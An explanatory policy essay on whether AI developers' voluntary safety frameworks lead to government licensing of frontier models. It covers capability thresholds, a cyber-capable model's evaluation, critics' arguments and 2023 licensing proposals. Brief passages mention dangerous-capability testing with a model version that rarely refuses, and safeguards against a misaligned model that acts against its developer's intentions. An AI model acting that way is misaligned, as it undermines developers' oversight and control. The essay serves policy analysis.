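# Are voluntary AI safety frameworks a stepping stone to government licensing?

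## What is a voluntary safety framework, and what is a license?

A safety framework, also called a scaling policy, is a document in which an AI developer says which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and which safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its first one in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December, and other frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) have since adopted similar plans. No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to write these documents at the time. A license is government permission that a company must have before it begins an activity, and that the government can refuse or withdraw. Critics charge that the frameworks make it easier for governments to require a license to build or release a powerful model.

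### How a framework works

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* describes the structure as "if-then": if a model becomes capable enough to do a certain kind of damage, the developer applies a matching level of protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has this structure and is a useful example because a model reached its top tier in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI begins by listing the abilities it tracks, currently three: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (a model speeding up AI research). An ability goes on the list if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, not possible with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

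OpenAI sets two thresholds for each ability. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing danger. In biology, that means giving a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model reaches "Critical" when it creates a danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, that means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems when given only a goal.

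OpenAI then runs automated tests on every covered model, having set in advance the score that would indicate the model may have crossed a threshold. Where it wants more evidence, it adds slower studies that use expert attackers, outside evaluators or laboratory work. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.

A model rated High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases it. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and may do so without the group's involvement. The board can reverse that decision.

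The Critical tier had its first real use with a model called Astra. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the cyber threshold, and it paused Astra work that did not meet its new security controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that the company's largest planned training run was also on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. In further testing, described in *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a new set of 20 recent ones, and during that test Astra discovered and used two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI declared the model Critical on September 1 and judged its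 own safeguards sufficient. It released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI partially paused development. Whether this satisfies an instruction to halt depends on when the company had "specified" adequate safeguards, and OpenAI also decided when that was.

### Who can change a framework, and what follows a breach

OpenAI changes its framework the same way it releases a model, with the advisory group making a recommendation and the chief executive deciding. In the 2025 version, the company removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers. It also allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. The company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.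 It was still rewriting the framework eleven days after the first Astra announcement, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic has revised its policy more often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version and the fifth of that year; it took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The largest change came in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company now separates its own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer stops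 alone, careless ones may set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Even if that reasoning is sound, Anthropic was able to drop its general commitment to pause without the agreement of anyone outside its own governance.

Companies also handle breaches of their frameworks internally. At OpenAI, any employee can raise a concern, and the company investigates and takes what it considers "appropriate and proportional corrective action". Anthropic has a similar procedure and also has a roughly annual outside review, which covers only whether it followed its main procedures.

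Whether a company has followed its safety framework can depend on how the framework is worded, as a dispute from February 2026 shows. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of doing so without the safeguards its framework requires at that level against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions). OpenAI replied that those safeguards apply only when the model can also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not, and it called its own wording ambiguous. The framework's safeguards for High cyber capability include protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no such condition attached. The watchdog's reading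 is the more natural one, though the description of the risk, next to the safeguards, does mention long-range autonomy.

Under a purely voluntary framework, the company's interpretation of its own text would have been final. But since January 2026, California law has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish or face fines. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

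### What makes a license

A license is a permission with three features. The activity is unlawful until the authority grants permission. The authority judges the substance of the application, so it can refuse even when the paperwork is complete. It can also withdraw the permission later.

Drug approval has all three. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use it as the model for what they call approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. In the United States, a company must get investigational status for a new drug from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before studying it in people. The company tests for basic toxicity in people without the disease, then for safety and efficacy in patients, and submits a very large dossier. The FDA reviews the dossier and decides whether to authorize the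 drug. After authorization, it can still require more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

Much of such a system's effect comes from outside the decision itself, so an agency that seldom refuses anything can still shape what every firm does. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost to firms is the experiments they run before the decision, and that firms test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard is probably higher than their own. A company that plans to submit more products also has a strong reason to keep the regulator's good opinion.

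OpenAI's procedure is rather like the FDA's, with tests, a written report on the results, a reviewing body and a decision on whether the product can be released. But OpenAI makes that decision about its own product, instead of an outside agency like the FDA.

### Eight steps from promise to license

Six other arrangements fall between a promise and a license. They differ in what a developer must do and, more importantly, in what the state can do to a developer that does not comply.

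| Step | What the developer must do | What the state can now do that it could not before |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary promise | Nothing, beyond general law | Ask questions and apply public pressure |
| 2. Transparency duty | Publish or report its framework, test results or risk assessments | Punish silence and false statements |
| 3. Incident reporting | Report specified failures, usually by a deadline | Demand news of particular events as they happen, and punish concealment |
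| 4. Registration | File with an authority before or while operating | Keep a list of developers or models and penalize those who operate off it |
| 5. Independent audit | Open its records and practices to an outside checker | Compel a check that does not rest on the developer's word |
| 6. Conduct duty with penalties | Meet a legal standard, such as reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Argue in court or in an enforcement action that the safeguards were not good enough, and penalize the developer |
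| 7. Power to block a particular model | Stop or reverse a release when ordered | Keep one model off the market, before any harm |
| 8. License for every covered model | Obtain approval before building or releasing | Keep any covered model off the market simply by not approving it |

About a year after its first policy, Anthropic conceded that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether any AI company was keeping to its plan. A transparency duty addresses that weakness, but a company could comply in full by honestly describing very poor safeguards. Incident reporting adds facts about what went wrong, and an audit adds someone other than the company to check, but neither gives officials a say in how safe is safe enough. Officials first get that say under the conduct duty, which allows a court or regulator to hold that a developer took too little care even if it followed its own framework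 faithfully.

A license differs from a power to block in what happens when the state does nothing. If officials can only block, a developer may release its model unless they learn of it, find grounds to block it and act in time. A developer that needs a license must wait for approval, so delay at a slow or understaffed agency has the same effect as a refusal. Drug regulators hold both powers. They can remove an approved drug from the market, and a new drug cannot be sold until they approve it.

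Some laws do not fit in a single row. A statute that requires a company to follow a framework it wrote itself goes beyond a duty to publish, because the state can punish the company for departing from the framework. It is still less than a full conduct duty, because the company decides what the framework says. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, summed up California's version for Nolan as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

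Labels can also mislead. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues sort the main American proposals into disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and find these categories malleable. If officials can reject a registration because they dislike the safety plan in it, the registration is in effect a license. So is an audit that a model must pass before release, though the auditor may be the one who can refuse. The test in each case is whether anyone outside the company can refuse, and on what grounds.

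Governments don't have to take these steps in order. Legislators can impose a conduct duty without a register of developers, or give a minister the power to block a model in a country with no transparency law. They could also go straight from voluntary promises to a license. Governments can also stop partway. Carpenter and Ezell note that a 2023 presidential order required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the US government, but did not require them to get approval. The steps are ranked by how much power the state has over a model's release. This has little to do with expense, since a thorough audit may well cost a company more than a lax license.

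Licensing can also exist de facto, if developers wait for official consent that no statute requires. Cooperating with the government is not enough on its own to count as de facto licensing. For example, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would work with government agencies to test Astra, but under its framework its chief executive still decided whether to release it.

### Deciding who is covered

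Every step from the second upward needs a rule about whom it applies to. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug law regulates the molecule, which is easy to identify. An AI model is harder to define, because developers keep retraining it, connecting it to new tools and making smaller copies. OpenAI faced this problem in its own framework, which applies to new frontier models, major changes in how people can use an old one, and minor updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. Its advisory group decides doubtful cases.

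Lawmakers want something easier to check, and they mostly choose between two measures. A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model, with 10^26 as a typical line. A cluster of 30,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about 96 days to reach that line, so a developer can tell before training starts whether the rule will apply. However, a compute threshold doesn't directly measure the abilities that worry people. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a figure Anthropic uses as an illustration in its policy, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations two years later, well below the line.

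A revenue threshold picks out companies instead of models. California's requirement to publish a framework, for instance, applies to large AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more (Fortune, 2026). Revenue is easy to verify, and the threshold exempts small firms, but revenue is a weak indicator of danger. A new, well-funded laboratory with no customers could train a very capable model and stay under the threshold. Legislators can combine a revenue threshold with one based on models, or change either later without touching the rest of the statute, so the same licensing rule could cover five companies in one year and fifty in another.

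## Who makes the charge, and what exactly does it claim?

The best-known attacks on AI licensing are older than the safety frameworks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a license for powerful models at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, and free-market writers replied within days. Anthropic published the first scaling policy that September. Anyone who cites those early replies against the frameworks is using objections that were written about Altman's proposal.

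### Licensing's first critics

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, published "Here Come the Code Cops" on the day of the hearing, according to his running list of writings (Thierer, 2022). The same week, the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity published *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI*. It argued that a license was easy for Altman to recommend because OpenAI already had billions of dollars in backing, while a promising startup would have a reason to stay small enough to avoid the rule. The group also called licensing "a backhanded attempt to license speech", because officials who can withhold permission can pressure a company whose chatbot's political slant they dislike.

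An essay in the newsletter From the New World compared licensing AI to "regulating statistics itself", arguing that AI is a set of methods that nearly every company will eventually use. It said the law should instead punish people who do harm with AI, as it punishes scammers rather than the inventors of email. This objection is much stronger against a license for AI in general than against a rule that covers only frontier models, which few companies can afford to train.

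Thierer came closer to describing a slope in *The Problem with AI Licensing*, a Federalist Society essay dated June 5, 2023, which he wrote with Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission. They predicted that Congress would get stuck on the details of a new agency and turn to transparency rules in the meantime. Under the heading "The Transparency Trap", they warned that a formal audit requirement would create "several veto points that opponents of AI could use to slow progress", and that such required sign-offs would amount to a license. Auditors would also have to rank values such as privacy and accuracy with no correct answer to guide them, and developers update their systems so often that many audits would be out of date before anyone finished them.

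Yet Chilson and Thierer supported voluntary practices, writing that private codes of conduct and similar arrangements "could obviate the need for regulation" and that audits are useful when there is market demand for them. On that view, a company's safety framework is an alternative to licensing, which is nearly the opposite of the charge. The only voluntary document they attacked was a government one, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

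### Howard's argument

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made the most thorough case for this charge. He criticized a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models, with licensing as one way to enforce them. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. People inside the companies keep full access and can use it to build better models, so their lead grows. Everyone else then has a strong motive to steal a copy or train one in secret. To stop them, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers, because volunteers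 can pool gaming machines over the internet to train a model. The licensing board would have the final say over who may build models, making it "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

Thierer shared Howard's worry about surveillance. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports his view that catching unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" monitoring. The easier it is to train a dangerous model outside a large data center, the more monitoring a license needs. A training run at the typical threshold of 10^26 operations is too large to hide easily, so licensing only runs that large would take far less policing than Howard feared. Howard's argument gets stronger if more efficient training forces regulators to lower the threshold.

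Howard also thought that a mistake would last. "Once we begin down this path, it's very hard to turn back," he wrote, citing leaded gasoline, which stayed profitable enough to survive until legislators stepped in. But the path he meant begins with controls on who may develop a model, and he welcomed disclosure rules. He suggested that the law could make developers explain how they built and trained their models, much as food companies print nutrition labels, though Chilson and Thierer had listed nutrition labels for AI as part of the trap.

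So the critics of 2023 agreed about licensing and disagreed about whether a transparency duty leads there.

### Accusations against Anthropic

In 2024 the investors at Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientist Andrew Ng fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have made safety protocols mandatory. By the following year the best-known accusation was about a company's motives. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, replied to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Pietsch (2025) quotes Sacks as saying that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

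In those two sentences, Sacks discusses state regulation in general and mentions neither licensing nor scaling policies. Anyone who quotes him as evidence that frameworks lead to licenses has to add most of the argument themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rebutted the accusation within a week, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

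The debate over licensing resumed in June 2026. Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory testing of frontier models by outside experts, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. Two days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. Several critics concluded that the company had gotten what it asked for.

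Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, compared a passage of Amodei's essay with the order line by line. Amodei had asked that the government have the power to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside testing showed to be too dangerous, and Gyges found each element of the passage in the order, including an outside assessment that Gyges attributed to Amazon. The match is weakest on Amodei's request for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", which Gyges said the courts already provide. That would make the request redundant, since a company could always sue, so it is more natural to read Amodei as asking for safeguards that the order lacked. Even on Gyges's reading, Amodei wanted a power to block particular models, which falls short of requiring a license for all of them.

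The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* makes the larger accusation. It says Anthropic could get what it "has wanted all along", a system in which "the government must bless new AI models before the public can use them".

Among newsletter essays, Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, also from June 2026, comes closest to making the full charge. It repeats Sacks's accusation, treats the export order as a precedent for requiring a license, and predicts that Anthropic will offer a permanent replacement, "the FDA-style pre-release government licensing regime they've called for". The essay therefore covers motive and escalation, but its evidence is Anthropic's appeals to governments and the order itself, and it does not discuss scaling policies. It proposes a statute on frontier model safety with clear standards.

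Other critics blame officials. According to *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, companies' freedom to release models now depends on "standards devised in secret and enforced through discretionary executive power". If that is right, the danger comes from powers the executive already had and would exist even if no company had ever written a framework.

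No known text by a critic traces the whole path from a company's framework to a law modeled on it, and then to a mandatory license. Supporters of regulation describe the first step, from framework to law, more plainly than its opponents do. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford presents it as the normal way for an industry to develop safety standards. Companies write internal policies, such as Anthropic's, then industry and government agree on broader commitments, and the law eventually makes those binding. He compares this to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily before regulators wrote them into rules. A critic could fairly point out that the process ended with airlines needing the government's permission to carry passengers. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano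 likewise expects scaling policies to "help facilitate effective regulation".

### Four claims that can be tested separately

The charge combines four claims. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Intent:** the frameworks' authors want licensing | Statements or lobbying in favor of mandatory approval, especially from the time when they wrote the frameworks | Support for weaker duties only, or opposition to approval bills that had a real chance of passing |
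| **Template:** lawmakers copy the frameworks | Statutes that borrow their structure or terms, and drafters who name them as a source | The same duties in laws or drafts that are older than the frameworks or owe nothing to them |
| **Escalation:** the copied duties grow into a need for permission | Amendments or agency decisions that turn a duty to publish into a duty to obtain approval | Copied laws that stay as they are or get weaker, or licensing that arrives by another route |
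| **Benefit:** the authors' companies gain | Rivals that face higher costs for their size, or that delay products or leave the market | Rules that exempt smaller firms or fall mainly on the authors' own companies |

Critics often treat a request for any regulation as a request for licensing, which can overstate the companies' intent. Anthropic could sincerely want a transparency law and oppose a license. What Amodei wanted in June 2026 is also poor evidence of what Anthropic's staff wanted in 2023. Altman's testimony is better evidence of OpenAI's intent, because he proposed a license seven months before the company published its framework, although he could have changed his mind in between.

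Resemblance between a statute and a company's framework doesn't show that the framework was the statute's template. Both may require tests of whether a model can help someone build biological weapons because their drafters consulted the same experts. A document such as a bill analysis that cites the company's policy would be stronger evidence. Even proof of copying would establish little about licensing, because lawmakers can copy the duty to publish a framework without requiring a license.

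Whether companies profit from rules is a separate question from whether they sought them. Critics usually infer the benefit from compliance costs. Thierer (2025), testifying to a House subcommittee, quoted the line that "paperwork favors the powerful". Exempting small firms through a revenue threshold weakens this argument, but it doesn't address Americans for Prosperity's point about startups that avoid growing past the threshold.

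### When one step makes the next more likely

The escalation claim is a slippery-slope argument. Such arguments have a poor reputation because people who make them often describe the first and last steps without explaining how one leads to the other. They are sound when there is a mechanism by which each step makes the next more likely.

If licensing follows voluntary frameworks, that is weak evidence that the frameworks caused it. As models become more dangerous, companies may write stricter frameworks and governments may pass stricter laws, both in response to the danger. The frameworks are a stepping stone only if they make licensing more likely than it would be without them. If the chance of licensing were 10% without frameworks and 25% with them, the frameworks would matter a great deal, although licensing would still be unlikely. If the chance were 60% either way, perhaps because a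 disaster would bring licensing regardless, the frameworks would not be a stepping stone, even though licensing would be probable.

A sequence of steps is also less likely than any single step in it. The path might run from a framework to a transparency law, then to a conduct duty, then to a power to block, and finally to a license. If each of these four steps has a 70% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.7^4, or about 24%. Governments can skip steps, so the total chance of a license may be higher, but a license reached that way is weaker evidence that the frameworks led to it.

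The critics' writings contain several possible mechanisms. One is Chilson and Thierer's veto points, where a law creates auditors and procedures that people who want to stop a model can then use. This would apply to a framework once a legislature requires outside approval of it. A duty only to publish the framework gives opponents much less that they can use to stop a model.

Officials can also use an old power in a new way. In March 2024, Thierer told a House subcommittee that President Biden's executive order on AI had turned the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law for encouraging production, into a means of restricting AI. The export order of 2026 fits this pattern. Such a use could make a later license more likely, but it relies on a statute written for other purposes and doesn't require company frameworks.

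The Washington Examiner suggests a third possibility, in which companies that have suffered an unpredictable government order come to prefer a predictable licensing process. One intervention then creates demand for the next, as a slippery slope requires. To connect this to voluntary frameworks, a critic would still have to show that the frameworks helped bring about the first order.

Howard's example of leaded gasoline instead illustrates how companies that profit from a rule will defend it, which makes it hard to repeal, but may have no interest in a stricter one. A transparency law could become permanent this way without ever turning into anything else.

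Some of the same critics evidently believe that lawmakers can adopt safety rules without ending up with licensing. In his 2025 testimony, Thierer wanted Congress to override state rules on frontier models, but he also proposed that federal standards bodies oversee the models' safety and said Congress could give those bodies more authority. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry if it replaced the patchwork of state laws. Neither position would make much sense if every safety rule led to licensing.

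Voluntary frameworks could instead make licensing less likely. If legislators think companies are managing the danger well enough, they have less reason to pass any law. Chilson and Thierer hoped voluntary codes would have this effect.

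## Who proposed licensing for AI in 2023, and what became of the idea?

AI licensing made headlines on May 16, 2023, when Altman proposed it in more than one form. In his written statement to a Judiciary subcommittee, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for building and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". The aim was to make companies with the most powerful models test them before release, bring in outside testers and publish the results. Because he wrote "licensing or registration", Congress could have followed his advice without giving anyone the power to refuse a model.

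In his spoken testimony, Altman left out registration, telling the senators that the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He went much further when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do themselves. His first step would be "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, 2023) and could "take that license away". He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model would have to pass before release.

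Altman's answer to Kennedy describes a license in the full sense. It is the best evidence of what he personally favored in 2023, but he gave it on the spot, so it is weaker evidence of OpenAI's considered policy than a prepared text would be.

Altman said the scheme was meant for much more capable systems than those of 2023. According to the law firm Pillsbury's account of the hearing, he suggested that an agency could decide which systems to cover by setting tiers based on a model's size or, as he preferred, on what it can do, such as manipulating people or helping to create new biological agents. OpenAI later used capability thresholds in its own framework.

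The other witnesses disagreed with each other about licensing. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Several senators of both parties supported a new agency, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, was keen on licenses. Six days after the hearing, OpenAI proposed an international authority that could inspect systems approaching superintelligence, require audits of them and restrict their deployment.

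### Licenses for models, data centers and companies

Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and its president, Brad Smith, "echoed a similar message shortly thereafter", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). Guha and colleagues note that Microsoft's policy blueprint called for licensing both large models and the data centers that host them.

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Gregory Smith, an analyst at the research institute RAND, described how such a system might work. Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. Smith argued that a license for release alone would come too late if thieves could copy the model from a poorly secured data center during training. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had told the Senate that "we need a licensing regime", according to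 Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024). The head of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency "to license AI software".

In July 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would require a license for any generative AI platform with enough monthly users and annual sales to count as "dominant". The platform's executives would have to certify each year that it met duties on competition, privacy and harm. Guha and colleagues object that size is a poor guide to danger, since OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT.

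The most prominent congressional plan came from Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee where Altman had testified. They announced it on September 8, 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). An independent body would license companies working on "sophisticated general-purpose AI models" or on AI for high-risk situations. To qualify, a company would need programs for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could also audit applicants. A company with a thorough safety framework would have had much of its application ready.

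Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI laws and proposals, lists the plan as proposed but not enacted. Members of Congress introduced other AI bills in 2025 and 2026.

### The white paper of July 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), is the closest thing to a written stepping-stone plan. It set out how governments could move beyond self-regulation, and Howard's essay was a reply to it. Of the 24 authors, four listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere's research lab. None listed Anthropic, although the acknowledgments thank Howard and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark for feedback. According to a note on the first page, the authors did not necessarily endorse every claim, and their employers did not necessarily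 endorse any. The paper therefore shows which ideas were circulating among these companies' staff, but it is weaker evidence of what the companies wanted.

Anderljung and colleagues list ways to make developers follow safety standards, from mild to strict. They begin with self-regulation and voluntary certification, which they expect to be insufficient for frontier models. They still value voluntary schemes, partly because these "often serve as the foundation for other regulatory approaches". Companies that try out safety practices build skills and organizations that a regulator will later need. The practices can become agreed standards, which eventually "could form the basis for substantive regulatory requirements".

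The next option is a supervisory authority that enforces the standards. It could publicly name violators, fine them and, in extreme cases, bar them from the market. Such an authority mostly acts after a violation, whereas a license is required beforehand. Under a deployment license, a developer would have to show that it met the standards before releasing a model widely, much as a drug company must before selling a new drug. A development license would apply earlier and could require security against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. The paper's precedents for a development license include the special certificates that American law requires for experimental aircraft.

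They considered licensing "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also wanted governments to invest first in standards, tests and expert staff, because companies can easily capture a regulator that knows much less than they do.

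Critics can fairly cite this paper, which predicts that voluntary practices will prepare the ground for binding rules, including licensing. But it offers governments a list of tools to combine in no fixed order, and a government that took its advice could set up a supervisory authority and go no further. In the paper's account, voluntary work helps licensing in a practical way, because a licensing agency needs a test that an applicant can fail, and in 2023 the tests for dangerous abilities were still crude. Any company that develops better tests for its own use also makes a license easier to administer.

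Anderljung and Korinek (2024), who had co-written the earlier paper, applied its argument to real frameworks six months later in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an article for Lawfare. Anderljung worked at GovAI and Korinek at the University of Virginia. They described Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies as attempts to decide what level of risk is unacceptable, and wrote that governments and others would ultimately have to take part in those decisions. They called self-regulation "a welcome and useful first step" and listed a licensing regime among the possible later steps. For the riskiest systems, they suggested that a company might have to persuade a regulator that its model was safe enough, which amounts to approval before release. Their article is good evidence that some supporters of licensing welcomed the frameworks as a beginning, but not that the companies wrote them for that purpose.

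### The practical objections

Some of the sharpest criticism of licensing came from people who wanted more regulation. Tom Wheeler, who wrote the Brookings article, chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017 and oversaw more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. Broadcast licenses were supposed to promote competition, fairness and a variety of voices. Wheeler says the industry gradually got those obligations weakened or removed, until the licenses mainly protected the businesses that held them.

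Wheeler called Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea". He would keep the agency and the safety standards, apply them to all AI providers and drop the license. He modeled this on how the FCC regulates electronic devices. Even a talking Elmo doll had to meet the FCC's criteria because it emitted a weak radio signal. Wheeler's approach may differ less from licensing than it seems, since a certificate that a product needs before sale, and that someone can refuse, is in effect a license.

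Other critics doubted that any government could enforce a license. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that malicious developers can ignore the requirement. Governments could watch data centers for large training runs, but the runs keep getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later.

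Narayanan and Kapoor give the 2023 example of Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, trained on 384 chips for 60 days. They estimate that the training cost under $1 million. At the rental prices they quote, those roughly 553,000 chip-hours would cost between about $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Many organizations could afford even the higher amount. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a license would "at most, buy a few years of time".

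A delay of a few years could still be useful. Anderljung and colleagues observe that a model becomes less dangerous as society's defenses improve, and that safe models can help build those defenses. If a license delayed the spread of a model that finds software flaws, for example, companies could use the time to fix their software. The case for delay is weaker for dangers that nobody knows how to defend against. Licensing the most expensive training runs would also let officials see new abilities early, even if cheaper models later acquired them without a license.

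Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that licensing would concentrate the industry, leaving thousands of applications dependent on the same few models and exposed to the same flaws. This seems to conflict with the claim that nobody could enforce a license, since an unenforceable rule should not keep competitors out. Both could be true if honest startups obeyed the law and criminals didn't, but licensing would then reduce competition and still fail as a safety rule.

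Guha and colleagues argue that a licensing agency would need a standard for approval, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Car regulators can imitate common crashes, but nobody knows in advance everything people will do with a chatbot. Developers also update models often, so the agency would have to decide which changes require a new application. It would need scarce technical staff, and it would struggle to stop developers abroad. Carpenter and Ezell add that regulators would face deep uncertainty, meaning that nobody can put reliable probabilities on the possible harms.

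Safety frameworks partly address the objection about standards. A company can choose the dangers that matter most and test for those, such as whether a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, without having to predict every use of the model. A licensing agency could do the same. This does little to address the other objections, and the tests can miss a danger that nobody thought of.

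The FDA's work on medical devices offers some evidence on how licensing could handle updates to AI. By October 2022 the agency had approved more than 500 devices that use AI, and it has been exploring approvals that would also cover specified later changes. But those devices perform narrow tasks, and Guha and colleagues doubt that the FDA's methods and timelines would suit frontier models. In 2018 the agency's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months, long enough for a leading AI model to fall behind its rivals.

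Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) recommended weaker tools than licensing, namely incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight. These would let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without a large new bureaucracy. The paper warned that a single AI super-regulator could duplicate or contradict the work of existing agencies.

Supporters answered some of these objections. Smith thought the difficulties were real but "not an insuperable barrier" if the regulator had technical experts, computing resources and the freedom to act fast. Anderljung and Korinek expected licensing to cover only a handful of rich companies. They conceded that it might still concentrate the market, and proposed subsidies for smaller developers and antitrust action against the largest. Neither reply solves the problem of developers in other countries.

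American courts could also limit the power to take a license away. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on a Supreme Court case about drivers' licenses to argue that an AI company might be entitled to a hearing before losing its license. The paper predicts that courts would let the government act before a hearing in an emergency, given how much harm an uncontrollable model could do.

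### Altman changes his position

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, under a new president and before a different committee, for a hearing on winning the AI race against China. When senators asked how a licensing process would affect that race, he replied that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Microsoft's Brad Smith also testified, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that both men urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. Their companies had been licensing's strongest industry supporters in 2023.

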